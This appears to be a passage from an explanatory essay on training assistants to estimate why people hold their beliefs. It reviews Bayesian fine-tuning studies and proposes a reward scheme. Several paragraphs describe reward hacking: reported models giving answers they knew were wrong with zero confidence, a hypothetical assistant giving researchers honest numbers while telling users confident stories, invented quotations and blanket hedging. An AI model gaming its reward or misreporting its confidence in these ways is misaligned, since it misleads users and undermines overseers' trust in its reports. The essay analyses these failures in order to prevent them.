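Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two trained copies more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The copy trained on the program's guesses made the ideal recommendation 84 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the one trained by the oracle. Its uncertainty also matched the ideal program's better, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other copy.

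Training on flights also helped with hotels, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 percent, and with shopping for real products, where it rose from 54 to 73 percent. The benefit was less clear with 500 real people choosing flights. The untrained models did well with them from the start, apparently because most people want similar things, but did not improve as they saw more choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on assumptions such as everyone wanting the cheapest option. An assistant's accounts of beliefs could look accurate for the same reason, so its score should count only its improvement over the population baseline.

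In those experiments the model waits for evidence, whereas an assistant can ask for it. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the truth were known

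A question scores well if the asker can't predict the answer now but could if it knew the true explanation. "Do you care about towns near reactors?" scores badly in Ruth's case, because she would say yes no matter what had changed her mind.

Training raised the share of puzzles about hidden circuits that Llama could solve from zero to 93 percent. A version trained to imitate random questions solved 59 percent. In a film recommendation task, making the model write down its current beliefs about the user helped. It found the user's favourite film 35 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a version trained only on the questions and final recommendations. But none of these gains carried over to a type of puzzle missing from the training.

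### A proposed training scheme

No published work appears to have trained an assistant to explain people's beliefs using known causes. The scheme described here is an untested proposal for doing so.

Researchers would recruit people and plant many kinds of possible causes for their opinions, such as articles, conversations and party endorsements. Some would be decoys that could not have changed anyone's opinion. Other participants would make about a hundred choices, from which the researchers could estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute. Everyone would then talk about their opinions with the assistant, which would see only that conversation. The assistant would give a probability for each cause on the researchers' list, or estimate the person's weights, and explain its answer in ordinary prose.

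The score for weights would depend on how close the estimates came to the fitted weights. The score for planted causes would depend on the Brier score, the squared-error measure described earlier, which researchers can estimate for each group. The Brier score is what *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) calls a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best average score by stating the real probability.

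Rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. Naming the article would be right a third of the time, while saying "I can't tell" would never earn anything. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that fixes this by penalising mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. If *t* is 0.7, a wrong answer loses about 2.3 points.

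That rule has a drawback here, because an assistant that declines to answer earns 0 whether the conversation contained no useful evidence or the assistant overlooked some. If the assistant instead has to give a probability for every cause on the list, it can express "the evidence doesn't decide" by staying at the starting odds. That answer scores well when the evidence is missing and less well when the assistant overlooked it, so it needs no separate bonus.

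The researchers also have to choose the list themselves. Tan and colleagues trained models that picked their own answers and were rewarded only for the accuracy of their stated confidence. The accuracy of the answers fell almost to zero, because a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting no confidence in it. An assistant that chose its own explanations could likewise earn the full reward by saying there was no chance that Ruth's shoe size had turned her against reactors.

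The assistant would receive a fixed penalty for inventing a quotation. Software can search the conversation for the exact words, and a second model can check looser claims such as "you've often told me how frightened you were". For each question it asked, the assistant would receive a reward equal to the reduction in its error, minus a small penalty for taking the user's time. *RPS* (2026) uses a similar reward, based on how much each answer improves the accuracy of the model's picture of a user.

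Daniel, an invented participant, read an article about an underground store for nuclear waste and now favours building it. Suppose the article changed the minds of one third of the readers who now favour the store, and the rest already favoured it. Nothing Daniel has said shows which group he is in. Each answer starts with 100 points and loses 100 times its squared error, 50 points for an invented quotation and 2 points for each question.

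If the assistant is 95 percent sure that the article changed his mind, its squared error is 0.05² when it is right and 0.95² when it is wrong. The average is:

(1/3 × 0.0025) + (2/3 × 0.9025) = 0.6025

It could instead ask Daniel what he was telling people about the store a month ago. Memories of old opinions drift towards current ones, so suppose that only 60 percent of the people who changed their minds would say they had been against it, and that 5 percent of those who had always been in favour would say the same. If Daniel says he was against it, the probability that the article changed his mind rises from 33 to 86 percent. Otherwise it falls to 17 percent.

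| What the assistant does | Calculation | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is 95 percent sure that it was the article | 100 − 60 | 40 |
| Says the same and invents a quotation from Daniel | 100 − 60 − 50 | −10 |
| Says the evidence doesn't decide, with a one in three chance that it was the article | 100 − 22 | 78 |
| Asks about last month, then says 86 or 17 percent | 100 − 14 − 2 | 84 |
| Asks a question that separates nothing, then says one in three | 100 − 22 − 2 | 76 |

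Daniel would read the prose, though, and the assistant could learn to give the researchers an honest number while writing a confident explanation for him. The researchers could prevent this by having someone who sees only the prose estimate how likely it makes the article sound, and using that estimate to score the assistant.

### How the training could go wrong

A model could learn which causes the researchers tend to use. If most of the training conversations involved a recent article, it might start asking every user what they had read lately and blaming whatever they mentioned. Decoys would discourage this, but only for the kinds of influence included in training. A better check is to leave one kind out of training, such as conversations with friends, and test whether the model can recognise it. Llama's questioning skill failed on unfamiliar puzzles, which is a reason to expect that the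 model would struggle.

Hedging is harder to prevent. In Daniel's case, an assistant that always repeats the starting odds gets 78 points, only 6 fewer than one that asks a good question. That score would often be fair, since the interview study found that transcripts seldom contain evidence that favors one choice over another. The training data should therefore include plenty of conversations in which the evidence is so strong that repeating "one in three" would mean ignoring it, such as one where a participant has an old message arguing the other side.

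Small changes to the reward can also make a model less accurate. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, a model earned 1 point for a right answer and lost points for misjudging its confidence. Doubling that penalty meant that a model with less than a one-half chance of being right would, in theory, score better by giving a wrong answer with no confidence. The model trained with the doubled penalty got 53 percent of the easiest questions and 10 percent of the hardest right, compared with 63 and 21 percent for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Questions like Ruth's would be among the hard ones.

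Later training on users' ratings could also undo the gains, because it would again reward confident stories. The company could limit the damage by using ratings only to choose between answers that scored equally well for accuracy, so that users influenced the tone but not the content. It would also need to repeat the accuracy tests afterwards.

The hardest step is going from explaining the effect of last week's article to explaining a belief that someone has held for decades. Skills can carry over between tasks, as Gemma's did from flights to shopping, but a good probability also depends on how common each cause is. In the experiment, the researchers decide how many people read the article and can measure how many it affected. An assistant trained on Daniel and people like him might tell Ruth there is a one in three chance that Three Mile Island shaped her view, because that was the usual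 figure in its training. The real share of opponents from her town whose views were shaped by the accident could be 5 percent or 80 percent.

Long-term studies could supply some of these starting odds. For instance, researchers could follow randomly assigned college roommates for twenty years and train the assistant on their accounts of why they hold their opinions. This would help the assistant explain opinions that a roommate may have influenced. No one is randomly assigned to grow up near a damaged reactor, so the assistant would also have to learn to say when it doesn't know the starting odds.
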